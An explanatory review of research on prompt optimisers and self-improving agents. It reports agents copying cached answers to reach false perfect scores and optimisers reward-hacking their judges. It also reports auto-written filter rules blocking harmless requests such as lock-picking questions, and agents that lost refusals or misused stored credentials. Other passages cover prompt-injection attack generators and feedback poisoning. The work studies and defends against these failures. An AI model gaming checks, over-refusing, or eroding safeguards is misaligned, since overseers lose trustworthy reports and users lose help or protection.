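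In the main experiment, Slater sent 520 harmful requests from a public collection to a small open model with no safety training. In each of five trials, the system started with no rules and wrote an average of 240. On average, 0.27% of the requests produced a harmful answer that reached the user. Slater then tried the rules on 260 harmless requests, and they blocked 4.38% of them. At that rate, the shop, with 300 conversations a day, would turn away about 13 honest customers daily. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made filter from Meta, did worse on both counts, missing 7.88% of the harmful requests and blocking 43% of the harmless ones.

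The 0.27% rate is weak evidence that the self-written rules work, though, because the Adjudicator stops nearly all the harmful answers by itself. Slater acknowledges that the rate would stay low without any rules. The Adjudicator is also used to measure the rate, so an attack that it failed to recognise might not have counted as a success. Slater checked it on 400 examples, and it caught all 200 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 8 of the 200 safe ones.

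In a more direct test of the rules, the system wrote them from half of the collection, then Slater froze them and sent the other half. The rules blocked 178 of the 260 new requests, and the Adjudicator caught 81 of the remaining 82. So the rules work on new requests, at least when those come from the same collection of blunt, single-message requests. Slater did not test longer conversations or hidden instructions.

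The false alarms seem to come from the rules that match word patterns. With only these rules, the system blocked 279 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, while with only similarity rules it blocked 36 harmful requests and no harmless ones. One of the pattern rules blocks requests about how to pick a lock. This creates a policy that nobody at the company chose, under which a locked-out tenant would get the same refusal as a burglar.

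Slater argues that this is acceptable because human release cycles are too slow. A system with fixed defences stays exposed while people work on a fix, as the shop would during a two-week review. Having experts write the rules would bring back that delay.

But the argument is weaker for Slater's own design than for the shop. The Adjudicator can block a new attack the first time it appears, before any rule exists, so waiting for a human to approve the rule wouldn't leave users exposed. Someone could review the day's new rules each evening, and until then repeats of the attack would go through the Adjudicator, which takes about a second, instead of the Warden, which takes about 15 milliseconds. Instant rules make more sense when the harm shows up only afterwards, as with a refund in the payment log, because each hour of delay can cost money. Slater also warns that an attacker could cause the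 system to write rules that block legitimate users, but did not test how easily this could happen.

### Thousands of attacks, few weaknesses

Both retraining and automatic patching depend on what the generator finds, and many successful attacks may exploit the same few weaknesses. Suppose the shop's generator finds 1,000 successful attacks, and 990 of them are versions of the false claim that staff had agreed to a refund. Training on all 1,000 might fix that weakness thoroughly but do little about other weaknesses.

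He and colleagues tested whether a bigger collection of attacks gives a better defence. They ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. On Llama-8B the two collections were nearly the same size. The researchers then retrained each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning, and attacked the retrained models with three methods not used in the training. The table shows how often the most successful of the three hijacked the agent, as a percentage of 40 test tasks. The last column covers PIPETTE, the researchers' own generator.

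| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

In three of the four rows, agents trained on PISmith's larger collection were easier to hijack than those trained on RL-Hammer's. The largest difference is in the first row, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other differences are one or two tasks each, which could easily be chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates measure how the agents do on known weak spots. Because the comparison is only between retrained agents,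 it doesn't show that retraining was worse than leaving the model alone.

PIPETTE collected the most attacks and produced the agents that were hardest to hijack, so collecting many attacks did no harm in itself. He and colleagues think variety explains the difference. An attacker that gets the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one will tend to repeat it. PISmith and RL-Hammer include rewards for variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it earned the variety reward by rewording an attack or adding irrelevant text. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

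*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after generated attacks, most of them built on two templates, were added to a model's training. It also cites Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tool output left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

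Retraining can also make an agent worse at its job. Before retraining, Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks with no attack present. Fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection cut that to 15%, possibly because the model learned to give up whenever a document contained anything that looked like an instruction. An owner who looked only at the attack success rate would have missed this drop. A retraining method that He and colleagues designed to avoid the problem kept the figure at 41%.

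### Measuring variety

PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for attacks that use a new strategy:

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1-f)$$

Here s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and f is a familiarity score from 0 to 1 for how fully the strategies already found explain the attack. A working attack with a familiarity score of 0.9 gets 0.1, and one with a familiarity score of 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed attack gets 0 however original it is. A language model assigns the familiarity score, so it can be wrong, as any judge's score can.

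Damianakis and Psounis measure variety against a published catalogue of attacks on AI agents, which has six classes and 34 techniques. Coverage is the share of these that produced at least one success. If the shop's 1,000 successes use only two of the 34 techniques, coverage is 6%, and another thousand of the same kinds would leave it there. They also compare pairs of successful attacks. If A and B are the sets of techniques used in two attacks, the distance between them is

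$$J = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two attacks that use the same techniques have a distance of 0, and two with none in common have a distance of 1. If each attack uses two techniques and one of them is shared, the pair has one technique in common out of three in total, so the distance is two thirds. The average distance over all pairs is lower when a collection contains many near-copies.

An attack search can succeed more often but find fewer distinct weaknesses. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a search that kept exploiting what already worked broke 45.5% of its targets and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while one that kept exploring broke 40.0% and found 81. The exploring search was more useful for a company that wants to fix its system. Variety also affects how safe a system appears. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only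 36% when the attacker concentrated on a single kind of attack.

AUTOPI, their own generator, works through the catalogue systematically. It covered more than 90% of the techniques against one open model, while none of its rivals got above 65%. Some of that lead is expected because the same catalogue guides and scores the attacks, so the researchers also compared the attacks using measures that don't rely on it. Any catalogue also leaves out kinds of attack that nobody has described yet. The shop could report coverage next to the success rate. It could also keep some kinds of attack out of training, as OpenAI did with its coding scenarios, so that the final test includes something new to the model.

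## Why can a rewritten prompt score higher and do the job worse?

OpenAI's summariser could pass its tests with a prompt that told it not to summarise, which nobody who wanted a summary would have asked for. It could pass because a near copy of the source keeps the chemical names, the wording and the technical facts, and only one of the four graders, the length check, counted against copying.

### The score and the goal

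An owner's goal and an optimiser's score are two different averages. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes them as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \qquad\qquad \hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\hat R(x,y)]$$

For a prompt optimiser, π is the prompt, x is a case, y is the system's output, and 𝔼 means the average over all the cases that the system might meet. R is how good the output really is for the owner's purpose. R̂ is the score that the output gets, and has the same role as μ in the earlier formula. J is therefore the true objective and Ĵ the measured score. The warning sign, between one version of the prompt and the next, is

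$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1})>\hat J(\pi_t) \quad\text{while}\quad J(\pi_{t+1})<J(\pi_t)$$

The score can go up while real quality goes down. Suppose the shop's new prompt raises the assistant's score for resisting refund fraud from 0.70 to 0.82. Two members of staff then read 50 ordinary conversations under each prompt, without seeing any scores. They judge that the assistant handled 46 properly under the old prompt and 35 under the new one. The shop should probably go back to the old prompt.

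Nobody can observe J directly, so the staff's verdict is also an estimate. Staff make mistakes, but their verdict doesn't come from the score that the optimiser has been raising. The formal test also misses cases where quality stays flat while the score climbs, or where the flaw inflated the score from the start.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, groups several mechanisms under reward hacking. A system may exploit a learned scorer's mistakes, the cases in a test suite, or the environment where the tests run. It may also, without cheating, neglect qualities that nobody measures. For example, if the shop scores only refunds, nothing in the loop keeps the assistant polite.

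### Why a search finds the scorer's mistakes

An optimiser compares many prompts and keeps the winner, and a prompt can win because the scorer overrates it. Scoring mistakes often cancel out over many cases when someone picks a prompt in advance and only wants to measure it, but they are less likely to when the prompt was chosen for its high score. Some of the overrating is luck, which tends to disappear when the program tests the winner on new cases, but a consistent mistake stays. If the judge gives extra marks for long apologies, a prompt that produces them will win again on new cases under the same judge.

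A constant error does no harm to the choice. If the judge adds 0.1 to the score of every output, then R̂ = R + 0.1, every prompt gains the same amount, and the best one still comes first. The harmful mistakes are those that favour some outputs over others. (A constant error can still matter if there is a fixed pass mark. With a mark of 0.8, a judge that is always 0.1 too generous will pass a prompt whose true quality is 0.7.)

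Wahi illustrates the problem with five possible answers. The system gives a useless answer half the time, a middling one (worth 0.5) 30% of the time and a good one (worth 0.9) 16% of the time. Two rare answers are worth only 0.4 and 0.1, but the scorer gives them its highest marks, 0.92 and 1.00. The search consists of drawing several answers and returning the one with the highest score. Wahi's figures give these averages:

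| Answers drawn | Measured score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A small amount of searching improves quality a lot because the scorer ranks the three common answers correctly. With 100 draws, the search nearly always finds and selects one of the two overrated answers, and quality is slightly worse than with no search. The measured score rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop searching.

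Wahi then moved the scoring error to the most common answer, and quality fell from the start. Another version represented a prompt with limited influence by restricting how far the search could shift the system's answers. This limit kept true quality at 0.60 when the error was on rare answers, but when the error was on the common answer, true quality ended at 0.04 while the score reached 0.87. So limiting how far a prompt can move the system helps if the scorer is wrong about rare behaviour, but may not if it is wrong about common behaviour. The numbers are invented and don't measure how often either situation arises.

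### The broken judge that won

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways scoring failed during several months of prompt optimisation on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In the oddest case, an optimiser was rewriting a judge's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of software closer to those of expert reviewers.

One rewrite replaced all the marking criteria with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge replied in loose prose. The parser, which extracts the ratings from the reply, found none and recorded every rating as 3 without alerting anyone. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken prompt as the best.

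Four invented ratings show how this can happen:

| Program | Experts | Original judge | Error | Broken judge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average error | | | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

The original judge in this example rates every program one point too high. Because the error is constant, it still ranks the four programs correctly. The broken judge gives both A and D a 3, yet its average error is lower because 3 is near the middle of the experts' ratings. Average error was a poor measure for a judge meant to help people choose between programs. Checking whether each judge ranked the programs correctly would have exposed the problem.

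A similar fault can make the loop reject a good prompt. Another rewrite made an agent return its findings as a list. The findings were correct, but the scoring program could not handle a list and crashed. Depending on the setup, the crash either halted the whole process or gave the prompt a score of zero, which led the loop to discard it.

### Wrong labels, stock phrases and cached answers

The other failures Wahi reports came from bad reference answers, a judge's preference for certain wording, and answers left where the agents could find them.

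In the first case, a program converted contract reviewers' feedback into labels for the test cases. If a record lacked a particular piece of text, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer had said it wasn't. One contract lacked the tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly pointed out the omission, but the judge relied on the label and marked this as a false alarm. To eliminate the supposed false alarm, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The score improved, but the agent stopped checking for required tax clauses. The shop could make the same mistake if its feedback form recorded "satisfied" whenever a customer left the box empty.

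In the second case, the judge compared the agent's explanation of each contract defect with a reviewer's explanation, and gave higher scores to explanations that used certain standard terms. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. Nobody had given the optimiser information about the judge's bias. It tried changes and kept those that scored well, and adding the standard terms was an easier way to raise the score than finding more defects.

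In the third case, the agents could open files during the tests, and their working folders contained results from earlier runs, including the expected answers. Some agents found these files and copied the answers. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, whereas a clean run, without the cached files or any file access, scored 68.1%, or 32 cases. The same thing happened on five other suites, where clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Wahi noticed because one badly written case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet the agents with perfect scores had given it. A false 100% also leaves an optimiser with no failures to learn from.

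### How much weight the field report can bear

All of this comes from one author, who used one family of models and can't release the systems. Wahi's second paper cites the same incidents and adds no new experiments on language models. Most test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the largest had 100. Each pass rate comes from a single run, although Wahi says repeating an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case.

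The parser and the tax rules are the most convincing examples because they depend little on sample size. A reader can follow each chain of events step by step, and the same chain could occur in any loop with a similar parser or labelling program. The percentages need more caution. No suite in the report has a size at which 23.1% and 80.0% are both whole numbers of cases, so the judge probably scored different numbers of explanations before and after the change. The clean runs used for comparison also removed the agents' file access altogether, and Wahi mentions agents that timed out trying to use tools they no longer had. Part of the drop from 100% to 68.1% may therefore come from losing the tools rather than the answers.

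The report is also inconsistent about what caught the broken judge. According to the text, only a human audit caught it, but a later table includes it among 13 rejections by automatic safeguards.

None of this shows how often such failures happen, as Wahi acknowledges. On the largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The second gain amounts to only two cases, but it is consistent with a real improvement. GEPA's larger gains on HotpotQA also came on new questions, and because those questions have known answers, reward hacking is a poor explanation for the gains. The danger is greater when the scorer has to judge open-ended work, as it does for much of what the shop's assistant writes.

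Two results from research on training models give some outside support, though neither concerns prompts. Wahi cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that a learned scorer's marks can keep rising while real quality falls. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test of reward hacking with tools, in which a DeepSeek model exploited flaws in 0.6% of attempts and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive evidence about a single model family.

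### Why a better judge may not be enough

If a judge's mistakes cause the problem, the obvious remedy is to correct the judge. Wahi's judge tended to be too generous. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. The human expert gave that program 1. Another program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. In the contract work, a judge failed an agent that had flagged an illegal three-year lock-in, because the agent hadn't flagged a stray semicolon.

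Wahi made five attempts to bring the code judge's ratings closer to the reference ratings. With the original prompt, the ratings matched exactly on 25 of 54 repositories (collections of code). The first four attempts, which used tighter definitions, caps on the scores for known defects and extra checking steps, produced 24, 25, 24 and 23 matches. The fifth changed only the order of the reply, putting the judge's reasons before its rating, and produced 28. A language model writes its reply in sequence, so it can't base a rating on reasons it hasn't written yet.

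The gain over the original prompt is three repositories, although Wahi emphasises the rise from 23 to 28. This gain may well be real, since the average error also fell from 0.67 to 0.57, but it is small and is the best of five attempts. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39, so for most of the set the experiment shows one model's ratings moving closer to another's. Wahi acknowledges this and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

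The judge matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 repositories that Wahi used for tuning, but only 52% across the whole set. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. If those are the same 15 repositories that the engineers rated, which seems likely, the gap could also reflect the difference between human and model-made ratings.

Better agreement with reference ratings wouldn't settle the matter. Calibration, which means adjusting a judge to match those ratings, normally tests the judge on ordinary outputs, but an optimiser can make unusual ones common. Suppose the shop's judge is right about 98 of 100 ordinary conversations and wrongly passes the other two, in which the assistant refused a valid return but used the phrase "as a gesture of goodwill". If an optimiser puts this phrase into every refusal, the judge's error rate could rise from 2% overall to nearly 100% on refused returns. Wahi makes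 the same point in general terms and concludes that a judge's scores should inform the loop but not make the final decision.

### Losses that no metric watched

A scorer can measure accurately and still miss damage to things it doesn't measure. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested several versions of a prompt on three tasks with 30 cases each. The tasks were extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about the form of answers. One version added some general rules, and another used a full "improved" system prompt. The table shows how many cases the small open model Qwen 2.5 passed.

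| Task | Original prompt | General rules added | Full improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

An optimiser that scored only data extraction would accept either change. Even one that scored all three tasks together would accept the full prompt, which gained 15 cases overall but lost 10 of the cited answers. A total can hide a loss on one task behind gains on others. The shop would have the same problem if refund fraud and correct answers about oven temperatures both fell.

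The drop from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't generalise far. With Meta's Llama 3, the same general rules raised the number of good cited answers from 19 to 22. Commey wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks, and ran each case once. For the cited answers, the checks tested for citation marks and expected words, not whether the document supported the claim. Much of the gain in extraction came from the model no longer wrapping its data in explanations and formatting marks, which the original prompt had not prevented. The experiment didn't use an optimiser, so it shows only that these trade-offs between tasks occur when a person edits a prompt.

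In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used GEPA to improve how Qwen3 8B plays noughts and crosses. The best prompt made the model a stronger player, but in 200 games against an opponent that follows a simple rule of thumb, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6. The score rewarded results and took no account of variety.

The model settled into a few lines of play long before it played well. Some narrowing would be natural, because a player who finds good moves repeats them, but the model still did clearly worse than a basic program that takes an immediate win or blocks one. Sha and colleagues call the gain in strength modest compared with the loss of variety. They report a single optimisation run, so another might have narrowed the play less. Repetition hardly matters in noughts and crosses, but it matters more for a shop assistant that offers the same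 remedy to a customer who has already tried it, and it would undermine an attack generator, whose value depends on finding different weaknesses.

### When an edit changes the format or the judge

Even an edit that doesn't change the task can break a system. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Zhu examined changes to a prompt's wording, order or emphasis. Each answer had to follow a three-section layout. When the prompt stated this explicitly, the judges marked 8 of 48 answers as breaking the layout. When the prompt only implied it, they marked 34 of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. If another program reads the answers, as the payment system would at the shop, a broken layout may stop it working. An optimiser that shortens a prompt could remove a layout instruction, or even a safety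 instruction, because no test depends on it.

Zhu also changed the judge's prompt while keeping the answers the same. On one set of eight answers, written by Gemini and judged by ChatGPT, the average score was 0.0 under the first version of the judge's prompt, 8.0 under the second and 10.0 under the third. ChatGPT marked all eight answers as breaking the layout under the first version and none under the later two. Someone who saw only the scores might think the system had greatly improved.

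Eight answers are too few to show how often this happens, but the result weakens Zhu's main finding. The first version appears to be the baseline judge used to count the 34 broken layouts. If so, at least eight of those 34 would have passed under either later version, and the measured damage from the implied instruction depends partly on which version of the judge was used. Zhu recommends keeping the judge's prompt at one version and never combining scores from different versions.

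A company that uses a supplier's model as its judge may not know when that model changes. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation services, warns that a supplier can replace the model behind a service without notice. To illustrate what this might do, it cites the effect of changing the judge's prompt or reply format. Such changes shifted one measure of accuracy, roughly the chance that the judge scores a good result above a bad one, by about 0.04 for OpenAI's o3, and made GPT-5 and Gemini materially worse as judges. In a closed loop, a judge that becomes stricter can make a good prompt appear to fail, so the optimiser starts rewriting it. If the judge becomes more lenient, a worse prompt can pass.

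Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of examples. At regular intervals afterwards, the current judge scores one of these examples again, and the program tracks the gap

$$g = y(a)-h(a)$$

where a is the example, h(a) is the human score and y(a) is the judge's current score. Suppose the shop's staff gave an old conversation 0.60, and in January the judge gave it 0.65. If the judge gives it 0.72 in June, nothing about the shop's assistant can explain the difference, because the conversation is the same. One such reading might be noise, so the program accumulates evidence over many examples before it raises an alarm.

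Li tested the method on two datasets. On the first, the program correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs in which a newer Gemini model had replaced the old one, a change that typically moved scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter judge prompt was harder to diagnose because it also set off the alarm for the product. The program therefore attributes an alarm to the product only if the fixed examples raise no alarm within the next 300 items. With that delay, its diagnosis was correct in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 240 on the second.

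Many teams rerun a standard statistical test, with a 5% false alarm rate, each time a new result arrives. The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated testing, and in Li's experiments this approach did much worse than Li's method, raising an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results.

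This method requires people to score the examples in advance, and it can detect only changes that affect how the judge scores them. If the judge starts to mishandle a kind of complaint that isn't in the fixed set, the gap doesn't change. If the judge and the assistant change at about the same time, the program attributes the change to the judge, so a real decline in service can be mistaken for a change in scoring.

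## How can a rewriting loop weaken safeguards, by accident or by attack?

An optimiser can remove any behaviour its tests don't cover, including refusals. If no test conversation asks the shop's assistant for another customer's address, the safeguard against giving it out can disappear without anyone attacking the system. An outsider can also try to remove the safeguard through feedback poisoning, which means tampering with the scores or comments the optimiser learns from.

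### Coding agents that stopped refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured accidental losses of safeguards in agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Some of the agents improved themselves on ordinary programming work. The researchers sent these agents requests for harmful code from RedCode-Gen, a public test set, before and after the self-improvement and counted the refusals.

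In one experiment, a program named AFlow searched for a better workflow, the sequence of steps an AI agent follows. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and began with a single step that wrote an answer. AFlow tried changes for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the researchers took the workflow that did best. With that workflow, the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

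The new workflow, which did not look dangerous, had the model write three answers and then settle on one. Shao and colleagues found that this last step could favour a more detailed answer over a safer one. That preference helps with ordinary code but does damage when the request is harmful.

Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each of the three answers has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the last step always prefers an answer that isn't one. The agent then refuses only when all three answers are refusals:

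$$0.363^3\approx 0.048$$

That is close to the 5.6% the researchers measured. Three answers from the same model to the same request tend to agree, so this can't be the whole explanation. But it does show that an agent can lose most of its refusals while keeping all its safety instructions.

In another experiment, SE-Agent, running on the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and summarised the strategies that had worked. The model's weights didn't change, but with those notes the agent refused 54.4% of the harmful requests, down from 99.4%. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused led to a successful attack.

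The researchers tried simple remedies, each adding a sentence or two of instruction. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety reminder to AFlow's last step raised its rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Neither agent returned to its original refusal rate.

One of their simulations closely resembles the shop. A customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B stored its past conversations with the customers' ratings, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted the rule of thumb that refunds earn high ratings. Ten queries are too few to time the collapse precisely, but this kind of failure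 needs no attacker. In a separate set of hand-written cases of this kind, the advice to treat past experience as reference material cut unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

None of these loops rewrote a system prompt. AFlow changed the order of work, and the other agents accumulated records of what they had done. Those records are closer to a system prompt, because the model also receives them as text before it starts a task. Even so, the drop from 99.4% to 54.4% is not an estimate of what GEPA would do to the shop's prompt.

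### Loops that rewrite written instructions

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested something nearer to prompt rewriting. They worked with skills, written instructions that an agent looks up when a task calls for them. For 100 steps, GPT-5.4-nano revised the skills of agents built on five models, and the loop selected revisions by how well the agents did on harmless tasks. On average, success on harmless tasks rose by 9.6 percentage points. The share of harmful requests on which an agent took at least one unsafe action rose by 4.9 points. In every run, the final skills produced more unsafe actions than the initial ones.

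Instructions written by people can also weaken safeguards. When the researchers gave agents skills written by human experts, success rose by 8.7 points and unsafe actions by 12.7. A clear explanation of how to publish a post or complete a payment helps an agent do so for any purpose. The content of the text seems to matter more than its length. Agents took unsafe actions on 53.4% of harmful requests with skills that matched the task, 43.4% with skills picked at random, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. Better instructions for processing refunds, whoever writes them, may therefore also help the shop's assistant process fraudulent ones.

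In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the files that supply their own system prompts. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, medical appointments and bank records. They updated their instructions in response to ordinary feedback that encouraged them to be more complete or efficient. The researchers then froze the instructions and gave the agents new tasks that they could complete safely. The agents that had rewritten their instructions failed 93 of 240 safety tests (38.75%), while matching agents that had never changed theirs failed none.

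Those figures need careful interpretation because a search program kept revising the tasks to find cases in which the changed agent failed and the unchanged one did not. A fairer comparison counts every version of a task that the search tried, including the ones it abandoned. This comparison also includes agents that edited their memory or tools. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). The gap is still much larger than chance would explain, but neither percentage describes everyday use because the search chose these tasks too.

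The failures from rewritten instructions often began when an agent wrote a rule containing "always" or "all future" to satisfy one request, and the rule later overrode a general safety statement at the top of the prompt. The shop's optimiser might add "always give the full order details in the first reply" after complaints about slow service. This would please most customers, but it would also reveal a customer's home address to anyone else who had the order number.

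### Safeguards that cover for one another

A careful developer often guards against one harm in several ways. The shop might tell its assistant to check the order record, to require a login, and to send large refunds to staff. If each of these rules would stop a particular fraud on its own, the optimiser can delete one and the assistant will still pass the fraud test. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) calls such a deletion masked. The shop has lost a spare safeguard, but no test of the assistant's current behaviour can show the loss.

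So and colleagues built loops to measure this. In a simulated set of apps, an agent had notes containing login details, some belonging to a different user. Four written safeguards prohibited the agent, in different ways, from using them. A program proposed deleting one safeguard at a time, and the loop accepted the deletion if the agent then solved more tasks in a batch of 40.

About four tasks in each batch could reveal misuse. The researchers counted a prompt as protected if misuse stayed at or below 5%. Even at that limit, the chance that four tasks would expose any harm after a masked deletion is at most

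$$1-(1-0.05)^4\approx 0.19$$

In practice it was lower, about 6%. Of six loops that accepted any apparent improvement, five ended up with an unprotected prompt. In many cases the deletion hadn't helped, and the higher score on the batch was luck. When So and colleagues accepted only statistically significant improvements, all six loops stayed protected.

This stricter rule fails when a safeguard really does slow the work. In a second environment, one rule required the agent to ask an owner before deleting a file entry, and sometimes the owner didn't answer, so removing the rule really did improve task success. When the rule lowered task success by about 15 points, loops that tested on 20 tasks kept their protection in all six runs, while loops that tested on 40 tasks lost it in all six. The larger test detected the gain more reliably, which gave the loop stronger grounds for deleting the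 rule. More test data, which normally helps, made the outcome worse here because the score measured only task success.

The deletions in these experiments were planted, so the results show how a loop responds to a dangerous proposal but not how often an optimiser makes one. To investigate that, So and colleagues ran unmodified GEPA three times, scoring only task success. The results were fairly reassuring about the rules themselves. GEPA proposed two changes that actually relaxed a credential rule and kept neither. All three final prompts contained the original credential rules word for word, and none led to misuse with the DeepSeek model on which GEPA had optimised them.

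The trouble came from a different part of the prompt, the template for the agent's notes. In two of the three runs, GEPA had turned it into an instruction to log in with the stored details whenever needed. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules against using another person's login. But when the researchers moved the prompts to the weaker Qwen3-30B, the agent misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one prompt and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original prompt. Seven incidents are too few to support a broad conclusion, and So and colleagues describe this as a case study. Still, a company that switches to a cheaper model would create the same conditions.

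They tested two remedies. The first is to freeze the safety text so the loop can't edit it. In four runs this preserved every rule without reducing task success, although one final prompt had gained a tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. The second is to test each new prompt several more times, removing one safeguard each time, and accept it only if the remaining ones still prevent the harm. This also kept the loops protected, but where the safeguards slowed the agent down, task success fell by 35 points.

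### When safety is part of the score

An optimiser can also make a system safer if someone sets that as its goal. *SecureForge* (2026) used optimisers to reduce security flaws in the code that language models write, and GEPA reduced them significantly more than MIPRO did. The method suits code flaws because software can detect many of them, which gives the optimiser a fairly reliable signal.

Safety goals can conflict. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested an evolved set of safety instructions on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI. The full set cut successful prompt injections from 18.0% to 10.0%, but compliance with openly harmful requests rose from 0.0% to 3.3%. One clause told the model not to refuse automation requests over concerns such as spam or copyright, which may account for some of the increase.

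*SafeEvolve* (2026) handles the conflict by putting limits in the instructions for the rewriting model. The model must preserve permitted tasks, avoid broad refusals and keep its edit "bounded and auditable". It must also state the expected safety benefit, any possible loss of usefulness, and how to roll back the change. A reviewer can then compare the predicted effects with the results. But the model can ignore its instructions, so they are weaker than limits enforced by software.

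*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the most direct study of attacks on prompt optimisers, found that the choice of score can affect safety even when nobody intends it to. The study examined what an outsider could achieve without access to the model's weights or the optimiser's code. An outsider might send queries that end up in the training sample, or gain control of the service that scores the answers.

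GPT-4.1 played both parts, answering the queries and rewriting its own system prompt. It began with a one-line prompt to be a helpful assistant. TextGrad ran for 50 steps with ten queries in each. Every query was a harmful request from HarmBench, a public collection, with 100 requests for training and 300 others for testing. At the start, about 7% or 8% of the test requests produced harmful answers. The researchers reported the change as

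$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max(\text{ASR}_1,\ldots,\text{ASR}_{50})-\text{ASR}_0$$

where ASR₀ is the attack success rate before optimisation and the others are the rates after each step. The table shows the main results as shares between 0 and 1.

| Training data and score | Change | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, helpfulness score | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Harmful queries, a narrower helpfulness score | +0.16 | 0.24 |
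| Harmful queries, correctness score | +0.18 | 0.27 |
| Harmful queries, harm score supplied as the reward | +0.48 | 0.54 |
| Forged feedback in queries, helpfulness score | +0.23 | 0.30 |
| Forged feedback in queries, correctness score | +0.48 | 0.56 |
| Forged feedback, 10% of queries harmful | +0.10 | 0.18 |
| Forged feedback, with queries marked | +0.07 | 0.15 |

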